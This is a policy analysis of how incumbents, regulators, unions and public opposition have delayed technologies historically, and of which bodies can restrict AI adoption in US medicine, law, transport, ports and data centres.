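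Congress may act as well. On 24 March 2026, the House passed a bill to allow supersonic flight, and its sponsor argued that the United States must not fall behind "foreign adversaries", according to the Office of Congressman Troy Nehls' *House Passes Nehls’ Bill to Allow for Supersonic Flight* (2026). AviationPros' *Boom Supersonic-Friendly US Senate Bill Advances to Floor Debate* reports that a Senate committee later sent its own version to the floor with bipartisan support. Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* suggests that the sponsors may push for a final vote before the current Congress ends. A statute matters to manufacturers because a later administration could reverse an FAA rule by itself but would need both chambers to repeal a law.

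Nobody has a good estimate of what the ban cost. The only savings the FAA quantifies are $2.4 million in paperwork for flight authorisations.

### Modified crops in the European Union

Farmers in the European Union (EU) have grown very few genetically modified crops since 1998. Each crop needs EU approval, and in June 1999 the governments of Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would hold up new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. Under qualified majority voting, which had sped up the single market, this minority had enough votes to stop approvals.

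Approvals resumed in 2004. Two years later a World Trade Organization panel, ruling on complaints from the United States, Canada and Argentina, found that the delay had broken trade rules. The ruling had little effect on what European farmers grew. A 2015 law let each government ban cultivation on its own territory, and more than half did so. European farmers commercially plant only one modified crop, a type of insect-resistant maize grown mostly in Spain.

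The technology spread across North and South America instead, and European livestock now eat large amounts of imported modified soya. The EU blocked farmers from growing these crops much more firmly than it blocked their use. Julian Park and colleagues at the University of Reading estimated in 2011 that European farmers were losing between €443 million and €929 million a year, less than a hundredth of one percent of EU output. Because this small loss was spread over many farms, few people had a reason to fight the rules.

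The economists Gregory Graff and David Zilberman suggested in 2004 that European pesticide makers had reason to welcome those rules, because American companies were ahead in modified seeds. But Bayer and BASF, two of the largest European pesticide makers, were developing modified crops themselves. Public distrust is a simpler explanation. The dispute began soon after mad cow disease had made Europeans doubt official assurances about food, and shoppers saw no benefit from a crop that mainly saved farmers money. In December 2025, negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from the rules, but not plants that carry genes from unrelated species.

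### Printing in the Ottoman Empire

Western Europeans printed with movable type from the 1450s, but the first press for Ottoman Turkish, which used Arabic script, produced its first book in Istanbul in 1729. Jewish refugees from Spain had been printing there since the 1490s, and Armenian and Greek presses followed, so the technology was available long before the Muslim majority used it.

*The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2012) attributes the Ottoman Empire's delay in adopting the printing press to the sultans' dependence on religious scholars. The scholars told the population to obey, which made taxes cheaper to collect, and printed books would have weakened the scholars' control over knowledge. This explanation is close to the theory of political losers, except that the ruler protects a group whose support the regime needs. Other historians blame the scribes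 who copied books by hand, who would be incumbents in the ordinary sense.

The Ottoman sultans may never have banned printing. Many accounts mention decrees of 1485 and 1515 that threatened printers with death, but *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz, 2017) points out that no one has produced the texts and traces the story to later European writers. Other obstacles could help explain the delay: few people could read, Arabic script needs far more pieces of type than the Latin alphabet, and readers admired handwritten books. İbrahim Müteferrika, who ran the 1729 press with the sultan's permission, printed only 17 works and left many copies unsold, so demand was weak even when printing was permitted. However, the permission excluded religious books, probably the largest part of the market, so the unsold copies do not show that weak demand alone explains the earlier delay.

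The economic cost is equally uncertain. Jeremiah Dittmar found in 2011 that European cities with early presses grew about 60 percent faster in the sixteenth century than similar cities without them, but this is weak evidence of what the delay cost an empire with fewer readers and a different script. The 275 years are not a reliable measure of what incumbents can achieve.

### England's ban on exporting machinery

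From 1774 Parliament prohibited the export of textile tools and machines, and older laws forbade skilled workers to emigrate. Textile manufacturers supported the ban to keep foreign competitors from using the same machines. These incumbents used the technology themselves and opposed only its spread abroad.

Britain's bans on workers emigrating and on machinery exports were hard to enforce, because customs officers had to detect drawings in luggage and knowledge in people's heads. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, who rely on the historian David Jeremy, people smuggled workers, machines and blueprints out of the country from the 1780s to the 1840s. Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in an English mill, sailed to the United States in 1789 and was spinning cotton with similar machines in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. Richard Arkwright had opened the first mill of this kind in 1771, so Americans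 were about 20 years behind, and some of that gap would have existed without the bans. Parliament let workers leave in 1824 and repealed the ban on machinery exports in 1843, by which time English machine makers were demanding the right to sell abroad.

The case is good evidence that a country cannot keep a valuable technology to itself for long, but much weaker evidence about whether opponents can block a technology in their own country, where they can call on the police and the courts and see who is using it.

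### Containers and the dockworkers

The first modern container ship sailed from Newark to Houston in 1956. In *The Box* (2006), the historian Marc Levinson reports that loading it cost about 16 cents a ton, compared with $5.83 for loose cargo on an ordinary ship. Dockworkers loaded loose cargo by hand, and their unions could close a port by striking.

American unions used this power mainly to negotiate compensation. On the West Coast, employers agreed in 1960 to pay about $5 million a year for early retirement and guaranteed wages, and in return the union gave up rules that required unnecessary workers. After several strikes, New York's employers guaranteed registered dockworkers a minimum annual income. East Coast unions also won the right to pack and unpack certain containers within 50 miles of a port, which they kept until the late 1980s. Dockworkers' contracts still restrict automation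 in American ports.

In London, the dockworkers' union refused to handle containers at the new Tilbury terminal for about two years from early 1968. Shipping companies unloaded at Rotterdam and Antwerp instead, and the small port of Felixstowe, where the union had little power, grew into Britain's largest container port. Dockworkers were clearly incumbents, but their resistance accounts for only part of the time containers took to spread. Companies also had to agree on standard sizes, buy cranes and ships, and persuade regulators to change freight rates. Regular container service across the Atlantic began only in 1966.

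Economists have measured the gains from containers better than the cost of delay. Daniel Bernhofen, Zouheir El-Sahli and Richard Kneller estimated in a 2013 paper that containers raised trade between rich countries by about 320 percent within five years of adoption. Compensating a few tens of thousands of dockworkers was cheap compared with gains that large. Such compensation, which economists often find politically impractical, worked here because the losers were easy to identify, had a union to sign for them and could strike again if employers broke the agreement.

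### AT&T and telephone attachments

For much of the twentieth century, AT&T owned most American telephones as well as the wires, and its terms of service forbade customers to attach anything AT&T had not supplied. The terms were on file with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which could strike them down but left them in place because AT&T argued that outside equipment would damage the network.

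AT&T's ban on attaching outside devices to its telephones covered even the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep others in the room from hearing the conversation. Its maker complained in 1948 and lost at the FCC, but won in federal court in 1956. Thomas Carter, a Texan, then sold a device that linked telephones to two-way radios for people working in remote places. He had sold about 3,500 by the time the FCC ruled in 1968 that AT&T could not ban harmless devices. AT&T responded by requiring customers to rent a protective connector. It took more litigation, and until the late 1970s, before any manufacturer could register a device with the FCC and let customers plug it in. Cheap answering machines, fax machines and modems followed.

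Of the eight cases, this one has the clearest incumbent. A single company wrote the rule, gained from the ban and defended it for 30 years, and the regulator relied on that company for technical advice. The ban also lasted longer than the dockworkers' or taxi owners' resistance, because the FCC had authority over the whole interstate network and customers had no rival network to switch to. Nobody has reliably estimated the ban's economic cost, partly because the loss consists of products that nobody developed.

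### Ride-hailing and taxi licences

Most large cities required a licence to carry paying passengers, and many limited the number of licences. Uber started in San Francisco in 2010 without taxi licences and within months received an order to stop. It kept operating, and in 2013 California's utilities commission created a new legal category for ride-hailing companies. In New York State outside New York City, these companies needed a change in state law and could not start operating until 2017.

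Ride-hailing companies needed permission to operate by default, but they could start before anyone enforced the rule. By the time officials acted, many voters had the app on their phones. Builders of a nuclear plant or a supersonic airliner cannot start before the rules are enforced. Courts and legislatures still stopped ride-hailing in some places. Uber left Denmark in 2017 after the country tightened its taxi law, and returned in 2025 in partnership with a licensed taxi company.

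Taxi owners had good reason to resist ride-hailing. A New York City taxi licence sold for more than $1 million around 2014 and for less than $200,000 a few years later. Passengers gained more in total than owners lost. Peter Cohen and colleagues, one of whom worked for Uber, estimated in 2016 that American users of Uber's basic service received about $6.8 billion of value in 2015 beyond what they paid. A year without the service would therefore have cost users the equivalent of about 0.04 percent of US output.

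### What separates lasting blocks from short delays

Eight cases are too few to settle which conditions matter, because four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways and at least half of those combinations never occur in the sample. The cases can still show which explanations have obvious exceptions.

The size of the gain to whoever makes the decision seems to matter more than whether a technology has close substitutes. Containers cut loading costs by a factor of nearly 40, and the shipping companies that saved the money also chose the port. Close substitutes do seem to help opponents. Americans still had coal and gas when they gave up reactors, and subsonic jets when they gave up supersonic flight. But Uber and the Hush-A-Phone overcame opposition even though passengers could take taxis and telephone users could speak quietly.

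Foreign rivalry helped container shipping, since cargo that London refused went to Rotterdam. It also defeated England's ban on exporting machines, because other countries wanted them. Yet the Ottomans fought European powers for more than two centuries without copying their printing presses, and Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner while Britain, France and the Soviet Union were all building one. Rivalry appears to overcome resistance when a country or port would otherwise soon suffer a visible loss. Prestige and slow gains in knowledge were evidently not enough. The sponsor of the House bill now cites foreign rivalry as a reason to support supersonic flight, so legislators' views of what a rival threatens can change.

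Technologies are harder to block when consumers can see the benefits. Ride-hailing users noticed at once when a city took the service away, but electricity from a reactor is the same as any other, and modified maize looks like ordinary maize. People did notice nuclear accidents and the noise of supersonic aircraft. Shipping containers are an exception, since few shoppers thought about them. They succeeded because shipping companies and exporters noticed the savings and were large enough to act.

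The number of places where a technology can start fits these cases with the fewest exceptions. Ride-hailing companies could try hundreds of cities and shippers could try dozens of ports, and each success put pressure on the places that still resisted. By contrast, one federal rule covered all supersonic flight over the United States, one approval system covered the whole EU, and one federal agency licensed reactors. AT&T was likewise the main gatekeeper of the telephone network, and its resistance lasted about 30 years, much longer than that of the dockworkers or taxi owners.

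Incumbents were the main opponents in all four cases where resistance failed or gave way. In the three modern cases where resistance lasted, much of it came from people with no commercial interest in the old technology. This suggests that public fear or annoyance can hold a technology back for longer than an industry can on its own. One possible reason, according to AI Impacts, is that the public blames regulators who approve something harmful but rarely notices when they reject something good. Officials who fear blame are harder to win over with compensation than dockworkers, who may accept a pension.

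### Limits of the comparison

A forecaster cannot use these eight cases to estimate how often resistance succeeds, because historians and economists write about them only because something dramatic happened. Suppose that opponents delay 50 out of every 1,000 new technologies by at least 20 years. If historians write about 30 of those 50 but only 10 of the other 950, three-quarters of the cases they write about will show long delays, even though the true rate is 5 percent.

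Lists that researchers compile deliberately have the same problem. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gathers cases in which somebody seemingly had a large incentive to pursue a technology but did not. Such a list can show that restraint is possible and suggest how it works, but it omits technologies that people resisted and then adopted.

Historical cases can also understate what society lost when a technology was blocked. A complete block often leaves no company, customers or price from which to estimate the loss. Investors may also avoid a field because they expect not to get permission, in which case no regulator records a refusal. Even where records exist, a long block makes a technology look less valuable than it might have been. American reactors are expensive partly because the country has built so few of them recently, and that high cost lowers estimates of what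 it lost by not building more.

These cases differ from AI most in scale. As Erdil and Besiroglu note, few if any earlier technologies could have raised output tenfold, so the record of attempts to regulate such technologies is sparse. Where economists have estimated the direct financial cost of blocking a technology, it is less than 0.1% of output a year, so the temptation to allow it was far smaller than it might be with AI. AI Impacts also doubts how tempting its cases were, because it is unclear who could have captured the benefits, and it expects companies to find it easier to profit from AI than from cleaner air. None of the eight technologies threatened to replace most human labour, a threat that could create a far larger coalition of opponents to AI than the taxi owners or dockworkers had.

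The cases are more relevant to particular uses of AI than to AI as a whole. Legislatures and licensing boards usually decide who may sign a prescription, drive a truck or audit a company, rather than whether to accept a tenfold rise in output. Each decision may cost the economy no more than the restrictions on reactors or taxis did. But a hundred restrictions that each reduced output by 0.1 percent would together reduce it by about 10 percent, even though none was costly enough on its own to provoke a fight.

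### A range of delays

The cases suggest that a restriction that mainly protects an industry or occupation delays a technology by roughly 2 to 30 years. London's dockworkers held out for about two years, American taxi owners for three to seven, and AT&T, which had a national monopoly and a sympathetic regulator, for about 30. A forecaster should use the lower part of the range where a company can start in many places and customers quickly notice the benefit, and the upper part where one body controls the whole market.

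Delays are longer where the public fears a technology or finds it a nuisance. By the end of 2026, the restrictions on modified crops have lasted 28 years, the near-halt in starting new reactors 48 and the supersonic ban 53. None of the three has fully ended, so these are minimum durations. For a forecast that ends in 2040, the difference between 28 and 53 years does not matter, because either delay would keep a use of AI out of the figures for the whole period.

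All of these delays were local. While the United States built almost no reactors, France came to get 70 percent of its electricity from them, and the Americas planted the crops that Europe refused. A forecaster can therefore apply the range to a particular use in a particular country, but it does not justify forecasting a 30-year delay for the whole world. Nuclear power and supersonic flight also show that governments can revisit a policy after half a century. The US president ordered the change in both cases in 2025, but as of late 2026 the country still does not have the cheaper reactors or faster flights.

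## Who can block AI in the economy today

Nobody in the United States can keep AI out of the whole economy, but at the end of 2026 many boards, courts, councils and unions can keep it out of certain kinds of work. Most have power in only one state or county. Many rely on rules older than AI, such as the rule that only a licensed person may prescribe a drug.

| Sector | Who decides | Default rule | A use blocked | A use allowed | Share of US GDP |
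|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | State legislatures and licensing boards; Medicare for payment | Only licensed people may treat or prescribe | Illinois bans AI therapy, August 2025 | Utah lets AI renew prescriptions, January 2026 | 18% |
| Law | State supreme courts | Only lawyers may advise or represent others | New York court stops an AI avatar, March 2025 | Arizona licenses KPMG's law firm, February 2025 | 1.3% |
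| Road transport | State legislatures | Differs by state | Massachusetts governor drops plan to legalise driverless taxis, spring 2026 | Texas passes a permit law for driverless vehicles, June 2025 | 1% |
| Ports | Dockworkers' unions and employers | On the East and Gulf coasts, no new automation unless the union agrees | Contract bars full automation, February 2025 | Same contract permits partly automated cranes | Under 0.5% |
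| Electricity and data centres | Cities, counties, utilities and their regulators | No building without zoning approval and a grid connection | Tucson rejects a data centre, August 2025 | Federal regulator orders rules for data centres at power plants, December 2025 | 1.5% |

The GDP shares are approximate. The figure for medicine is total health spending, while the others cover only what each industry adds to output. Health care is about 8 percent of GDP on that narrower measure, which counts drugs, insurance and equipment under other industries. The figure for electricity understates its importance, since a shortage of power for data centres would slow AI in every sector.

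### Medicine

Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) notes that state and federal law do not let AI programs handle prescriptions. Utah found a way around this through its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024 and which can waive some rules for companies that want to test AI under supervision. On 6 January 2026, Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) announced an agreement with the company Doctronic for the country's first state-approved programme that lets AI take part in renewing prescriptions.

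*Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) describes a pilot in which a chatbot asks patients about their medication and medical history and checks a national pharmacy database. The chatbot then either renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor. Renewals last up to 90 days and cover only drugs that a licensed provider has already prescribed.

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the agreement only afterwards, according to its letter of 20 April (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). In the letter, the board called oversight of refills "a task reserved for properly licensed medical practitioners", as quoted in KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it, according to the state's reply the next day, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah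 Department of Commerce, 2026). The state refused to suspend the programme. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the AI office considered the system safe and pointed out that licensed physicians were overseeing it.

The board decides who may practise medicine in Utah, but the AI office did not need its agreement to waive the rules, so the board was not a veto player in Tsebelis's sense. The legislature had given the decision to the AI office, whose purpose is to test AI. The federal Food and Drug Administration could have been a second veto point, but it has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

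So far, Utah has expanded what AI may legally do more than it has reduced doctors' work. In the first phase of its prescription-renewal programme, a physician reviews every decision the AI makes, according to KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* In October 2026 the state also authorised AI to issue first prescriptions for acne, and WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that doctors must review all of those cases too. The programme will save much labour only if the state later drops these reviews or lets doctors do them very quickly.

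Other states have gone in the opposite direction on mental health. By November 2026, Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont had banned AI therapy chatbots (Ruder, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, 2026). The Illinois law, from August 2025, lets therapists use AI for paperwork and some other support but forbids AI to conduct therapy. The sponsor of a similar California bill wanted to let AI do administrative work and support clinicians but not practise psychotherapy (Ibarra, *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice*, 2026). The governor vetoed the bill (The Professions Cloud, *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)*, 2026).

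### How payment rules shape doctors' interests

These laws allow AI to assist a professional but not to replace one. *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care* (Fooken, Kalay and Uyanik, 2026) offers an economic reason why health professionals might prefer this arrangement. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, pays a radiologist for interpreting a scan and writing a report. Software that takes measurements makes the report cheaper to produce while the radiologist still gets the fee, but the fee disappears if software reads the scan without a radiologist.

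In their model, providers' gain from AI on each case is

s = B − θx,

where B is what they save through AI assistance, x is the number of paid reviews that AI replaces, and θ is the profit on each review. AI can help with a report before it can write one unaided, so B rises first and x catches up later. In their illustrative example, scaled to dollars, assistance saves $25 on a report and each paid review earns a profit of $50.

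| Reports AI can assist with | Reports AI can replace | Providers' gain per case |
|---|---|---|
| 42% | 12% | about $5 (the maximum) |
| 76% | 38% | $0 |
| 100% | 100% | −$25 |

A profession's early enthusiasm for AI therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will behave later. In 2020, radiology's professional bodies told the Food and Drug Administration that they supported AI assistance but opposed AI that interprets scans without a physician's confirmation.

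The model also includes a possible compromise. If providers can influence both how widely insurers cover AI and how many human reviews are required, the policymaker requires more reviews than are worth their cost to patients. The extra reviews compensate providers for lost income, so AI spreads more widely than it would if providers could influence only coverage. A country could then report that hospitals use AI in most cases while doctors still do much of the old work.

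Fooken and colleagues do not claim that money motivated any particular decision, and they list other reasons for caution. AI may perform worse in some hospitals than in others, radiologists may struggle to combine its predictions with their own judgement, and liability law tends to favour a doctor who follows the usual standard of care. But Fooken and colleagues cite evidence that physician groups' political spending affects state laws on what other health workers are allowed to do. One study found no evidence that deaths or complications increased when some states stopped requiring physicians to supervise nurse anaesthetists.

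Payment rules can also remove the conflict. Medicare pays for an AI eye exam for diabetic patients whose results no physician reviews. If the exam mostly reaches people who would otherwise have gone unscreened, few doctors lose income. Doctors in Danish public hospitals earn salaries that do not depend on how many scans they read. Researchers there have tested AI that reports normal chest X-rays by itself. If the model is right, Danish radiologists should have less reason than American ones to oppose such a system, although they might still worry about their jobs.

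### Law

State supreme courts regulate the practice of law, often with the help of bar associations, so lawyers largely write the rules that protect lawyers' work. In most states only a lawyer may advise someone else on a particular case or speak for them in court. But the rules reserve less work for lawyers than they seem to, because people may represent themselves and can ask a chatbot to draft their documents.

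Courts can limit the use of AI even by people who represent themselves. On 26 March 2025, Jerome Dewald played a New York appeals court a video in which a young man began to present Dewald's argument. When Dewald told the judges that the man was generated by AI, they ordered the video turned off. They were annoyed partly because nobody had told them beforehand.

A month earlier, Arizona's supreme court had licensed the accounting firm KPMG to own a law firm, an arrangement almost every other state forbids. The decision was about ownership and did not let software practise law. It may still matter for AI, because outside owners can pay for expensive software and keep the profit if it does the work of several lawyers.

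England's restriction is narrower. Its law reserves six legal activities, such as conducting a lawsuit, and anyone may sell other kinds of legal advice. In May 2025 the regulator of English solicitors announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law, a firm whose AI helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. Clients must approve each step, and the system may not propose case law. Named solicitors are responsible for its mistakes, but no one is required to redo its work.

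### Roads and ports

State legislatures mostly decide whether a vehicle needs a human driver, unless Congress overrides them. Many have allowed driverless vehicles for years. Texas is the leading example for trucks. In May 2025 the company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the driver's seat, and in June the governor signed a law requiring companies to get state authorisation for such vehicles. Within weeks of the launch, Aurora put a person back in the seat because the truck's manufacturer asked it to, though no union or regulator had required it.

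Unions have pressed for laws that would require a human on board. California's legislature passed such bills for heavy trucks in 2023 and 2024, and the governor vetoed both. The unions still got what they wanted, because the state's motor vehicle department did not license driverless heavy trucks at the time. In Massachusetts, Wilkins reported, the governor dropped the plan to legalise driverless taxis. Existing law kept them out, so drivers did not need a new bill.

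A labour contract restricts automation at ports on the East and Gulf coasts. Dockworkers there went on strike for three days in October 2024, partly over automation, and in February 2025 ratified a six-year contract that bars fully automated equipment. Employers may install more semi-automated cranes, but press reports at the time said that they must add workers when they do. These cranes may still move more cargo per hour, but they will save little labour. On the West Coast, the union's contract has allowed automation since 2008, and several terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach have automated much of their work.

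The East Coast contract expires in September 2030. Forecasters should take the restriction as given for 2030, but for 2035 they have to guess the result of at least one more negotiation.

### Electricity and data centres

A company that wants to build a data centre usually needs a local government to approve the site and a utility to connect it to the grid. State commissions regulate what the utility charges, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees long-distance power lines. Each is a possible veto point, and a large project may have to pass all of them.

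Local governments can also tighten their rules on building data centres. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has more data centres than almost anywhere else in the world, used to let companies build them in some areas without a public vote by the county board. In March 2025 the board began requiring its approval for each new project there. The city of St. Charles, Missouri, went further in August 2025 and stopped considering new data centres for a year.

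In the same month, Tucson's city council voted unanimously against annexing the site of a large proposed data centre. Annexation would have given the project access to city water. The developer then redesigned it to use less water and continued under the county's rules. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted about $98 billion of American projects that opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. Such totals exaggerate the effect on AI, since a company that fails in one town can often build in another.

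In December 2025, FERC ordered PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C., to write rules for data centres that connect at the site of a power plant. Utilities had objected to an earlier arrangement of this kind between Amazon and the owner of a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, arguing that other customers would have to pay more for the grid.

A nationwide moratorium would be much harder to avoid than a local one. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill to stop the construction of new AI data centres (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026, *Meeting the Coming Wave*). But the bill would have to pass both chambers and survive a possible presidential veto, whereas a county board can act alone.

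### Who wants the restrictions

In the historical cases, industries and occupations held back a technology for 2 to 30 years, while public fear or annoyance did so for longer. Knowing who is behind a restriction today therefore helps in estimating how long it might last.

Dockworkers won the contract limits on port automation, and a union of app drivers was among the labour opponents of driverless taxis in Massachusetts. In both cases incumbents sought the restrictions, although drivers also raise safety concerns. By contrast, residents who oppose data centres object to noise, water use and higher electricity bills, and most of them sell nothing that a data centre would replace. A pension or a share of the profits might satisfy a dockworker, but a developer would have to offer residents something else, such as lower bills or a quieter building.

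In medicine, opposition to AI comes both from groups with a financial interest and from groups without one. After Utah's medical board called for the prescription programme to be suspended, the consumer group Public Citizen wrote in support. The American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. Public Citizen earns nothing from prescription renewals, which suggests that the safety concern is more than a pretext. Doctors may also be right, even though they earn money from renewals. In Illinois, an association of social workers backed the ban on AI therapy, and many people with no financial interest were also worried about what chatbots tell vulnerable users.

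The economist Bruce Yandle named such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983, after the Baptists who made the moral argument for bans on Sunday liquor sales and the bootleggers who gained customers from the bans. Such an alliance is harder to defeat than either group alone, because its opponents have to both compensate the incumbents and answer the safety argument.

One way to tell the motives apart is to check whether a group applies the same standard to AI that raises its members' income. In mammography, software that marks suspicious areas for a radiologist spread after Medicare began paying for it in 2001. Fooken and colleagues cite large studies that found no gain in accuracy. Caution about unproven technology evidently did not prevent the software's adoption when the radiologist kept the fee. A second test is whether opponents say what evidence would change their minds. Utah's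 programme should produce such evidence, because doctors in it check the AI's decisions.

### Andreessen's argument

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, thinks that legal barriers will limit AI's effect on the whole economy. Andreessen co-leads a task force on jobs and productivity for the chairman of the Federal Reserve, Kevin Warsh, and previewed its argument at the San Francisco Fed on 16 November 2026. *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy* (Brown, 2026) reports that Andreessen divides the economy into technology and media, where innovation raises productivity and lowers prices, and health care, education and housing, which "are not legally allowed to have rapid change". Andreessen therefore expects AI's economic effects to disappoint both optimists and pessimists. AI may destroy fewer jobs than people fear, but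 growth may also rise very little.

Eli Dourado made a similar argument in 2023 about a slightly different list of sectors. Andreessen's three sectors account for roughly 40 percent of GDP, with about 18 percent in health care, 6 in education and 16 in housing. If these sectors really cannot change, they are large enough to rule out explosive growth for a long time. But much of the housing figure is rent, including the rent that official statistics assume homeowners pay themselves. Even without zoning laws, better software would do little to raise this part of GDP in the short run.

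A remark at the same event is evidence against taking the claim literally. Erik Wexler, who runs the non-profit hospital group Providence, said that AI tools that transcribe appointments save some physicians two to four hours of paperwork a day. If a doctor who works ten hours a day saves three and spends all of them on patients, that doctor can see about 40 percent more patients. That would be a rapid change, and it would not require a new law.

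The evidence is limited, however. Wexler described some physicians and gave no average. Doctors who use the saved hours to go home earlier are better off, but GDP stays the same. Most importantly, the law already lets doctors hand their notes over to software. Fooken and colleagues expect doctors to welcome this kind of assistance, so notes show little about what will happen when AI can replace the consultation. Andreessen's claim is too strong as a description of current law, but everything Wexler said is consistent with a weaker version, that the law makes it hard to replace licensed workers.

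Housing fits Andreessen's argument best. Estate agents may use AI to write listings, and architects may use it to draw plans, but a town that refuses to rezone land will still get no new homes. The argument is weaker in education because American schools and colleges have no general rule against AI, though teachers' licences and contracts may stop it from replacing staff.

### Adoption in regulated and unregulated sectors

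Heavily regulated sectors are not the ones using AI least, which suggests that regulation is not the main obstacle to using it. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a Federal Reserve staff note, compared a Census Bureau survey of firms with a separate survey of workers, both from late 2025.

| Sector | Are occupational licences common? | Firms using AI | Workers using generative AI |
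|---|---|---|---|
| Information (software, media) | No | 37% | 70% |
| Professional services (law, accounting, consulting) | In part | 33% | 62% |
| Finance | Yes | 30% | 63% |
| Real estate and rental | Yes | 24% | 58% |
| Wholesale trade | No | 13% | 48% |
| Hotels and restaurants | No | 8% | 21% |

Sectors where people work at desks use AI the most, whether or not they need licences. Banks and insurers are among the most regulated firms in the country, yet they use AI far more than hotels do. Allen found that health care lags behind finance and professional services, but suggested that classification explains part of the gap, since official statistics count drug companies as manufacturers and many research firms as professional services.

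Newer figures show much the same pattern. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8 percent of all firms used AI on 3 May 2026, compared with 33.9 percent in finance and insurance and about 14 percent in retail. National survey data in the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* show education among the sectors that use AI most, which fits poorly with Andreessen's argument. But the survey counts private tutors and training companies as education businesses, so the result may be weak evidence about public schools.

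Ramp, a company that handles other firms' spending, finds much higher rates than the Census. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of the businesses in Ramp's index paid for AI in September 2026. The index is based on spending through Ramp, whose customers may be keener on new technology than the average firm, so its level is not comparable with the Census figure. Its ranking of industries is still useful, and health care came fifth of seven, behind manufacturing and retail but ahead of construction and of hotels and restaurants.

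These rates count any use of AI, so they are a poor test of Andreessen's weaker claim. A hospital that uses AI for notes counts the same as one that lets it treat patients. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, has more detail on how firms use AI. Two-thirds of firms that use AI rely on it only to help people with their tasks, 57 percent use it in three or fewer areas of the business, and only 2 percent have cut jobs because of it.

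Such shallow use is common well beyond the regulated sectors. Carollo, Crane and colleagues also find in a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), that adoption is growing rapidly, but most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and its effect on national productivity still appears small. No law stops a wholesaler from automating its orders, so something else must be holding back many of these firms. Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026) attributes the pace of adoption to the firms themselves, which supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view that organisations change slowly.

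Regulation may matter more later, because rules that reserve whole tasks for people have little effect while firms use AI mainly as an assistant. If wholesalers start to replace staff with AI and hospitals do not, the difference between them will be a better measure of how much the rules limit automation, but that comparison is not yet possible in 2026.

### What parties and the public want

National politicians could tighten or loosen many of these rules. To study how they talk about AI and work, Chueri and Törnberg collected 1.5 million speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used a language model to find and classify the 5,317 speeches that dealt with AI and work, and checked its output against the judgments of human readers. They then sorted the speakers' proposed responses into four groups.

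| Proposed response | Share of mentions |
|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | 55.2% |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% |
| Training | 20.6% |
| Compensation | 2.3% |

Parties differ mainly in whether they see AI as a threat to workers. About nine in ten radical-left speeches with a clear view called it a threat. Conservative, liberal, Christian democratic and radical-right speakers mentioned opportunities in at least 80 percent of theirs. The radical right did so even though workers whose jobs are exposed to automation are more likely to vote for it. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often. Parties in government were more favourable to AI than those in opposition, so a party that campaigns against automation may become less hostile once it has to deliver growth.

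These results suggest that few national parliaments are close to broadly restricting AI at work. The group "regulation and restriction" also includes mild measures. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes a typical one, a state bill under which employers could still use AI in decisions about workers. The bill would prohibit them from dismissing or disciplining workers solely on the basis of an automated decision, and would require a human to corroborate any decision that relied mainly on one.

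But speeches are a limited guide to resistance. Even in 2026, AI and work took up well below one percent of parliamentary debate, and organised groups tend to have most success on issues that few politicians or voters follow. Most of the American restrictions above came from state governments, city councils, courts and a labour contract, none of which the study covers. The rarity of compensation proposals also matters, because workers who can block AI have little reason to expect payment for giving way if hardly any politicians are proposing it.

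American speeches in Chueri and Törnberg's collection leaned strongly towards opportunity, but the American public is more wary. In AP-NORC's poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64 percent of US adults said AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly. This gap between the speeches and public opinion gives politicians a reason to take up the issue.

The poll asked about AI in general, but the bodies that decide on its use consider specific proposals. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still want it to renew a prescription at midnight. The same person may also object strongly to a data centre at the end of their street, and the county board will hear that objection first.

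## How AI may get around its opponents

A licensing board, a union or a county can block AI only in the work or place it controls. Many people who expect fast growth therefore think companies can avoid most fights with opponents by using AI where those opponents have little power. Companies can also spend money to weaken them.

### Rivalry between states

Governments want AI for wealth and military power, and each fears falling behind. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that holding back AI-driven growth would generally take lasting global coordination, which this rivalry makes hard to sustain.

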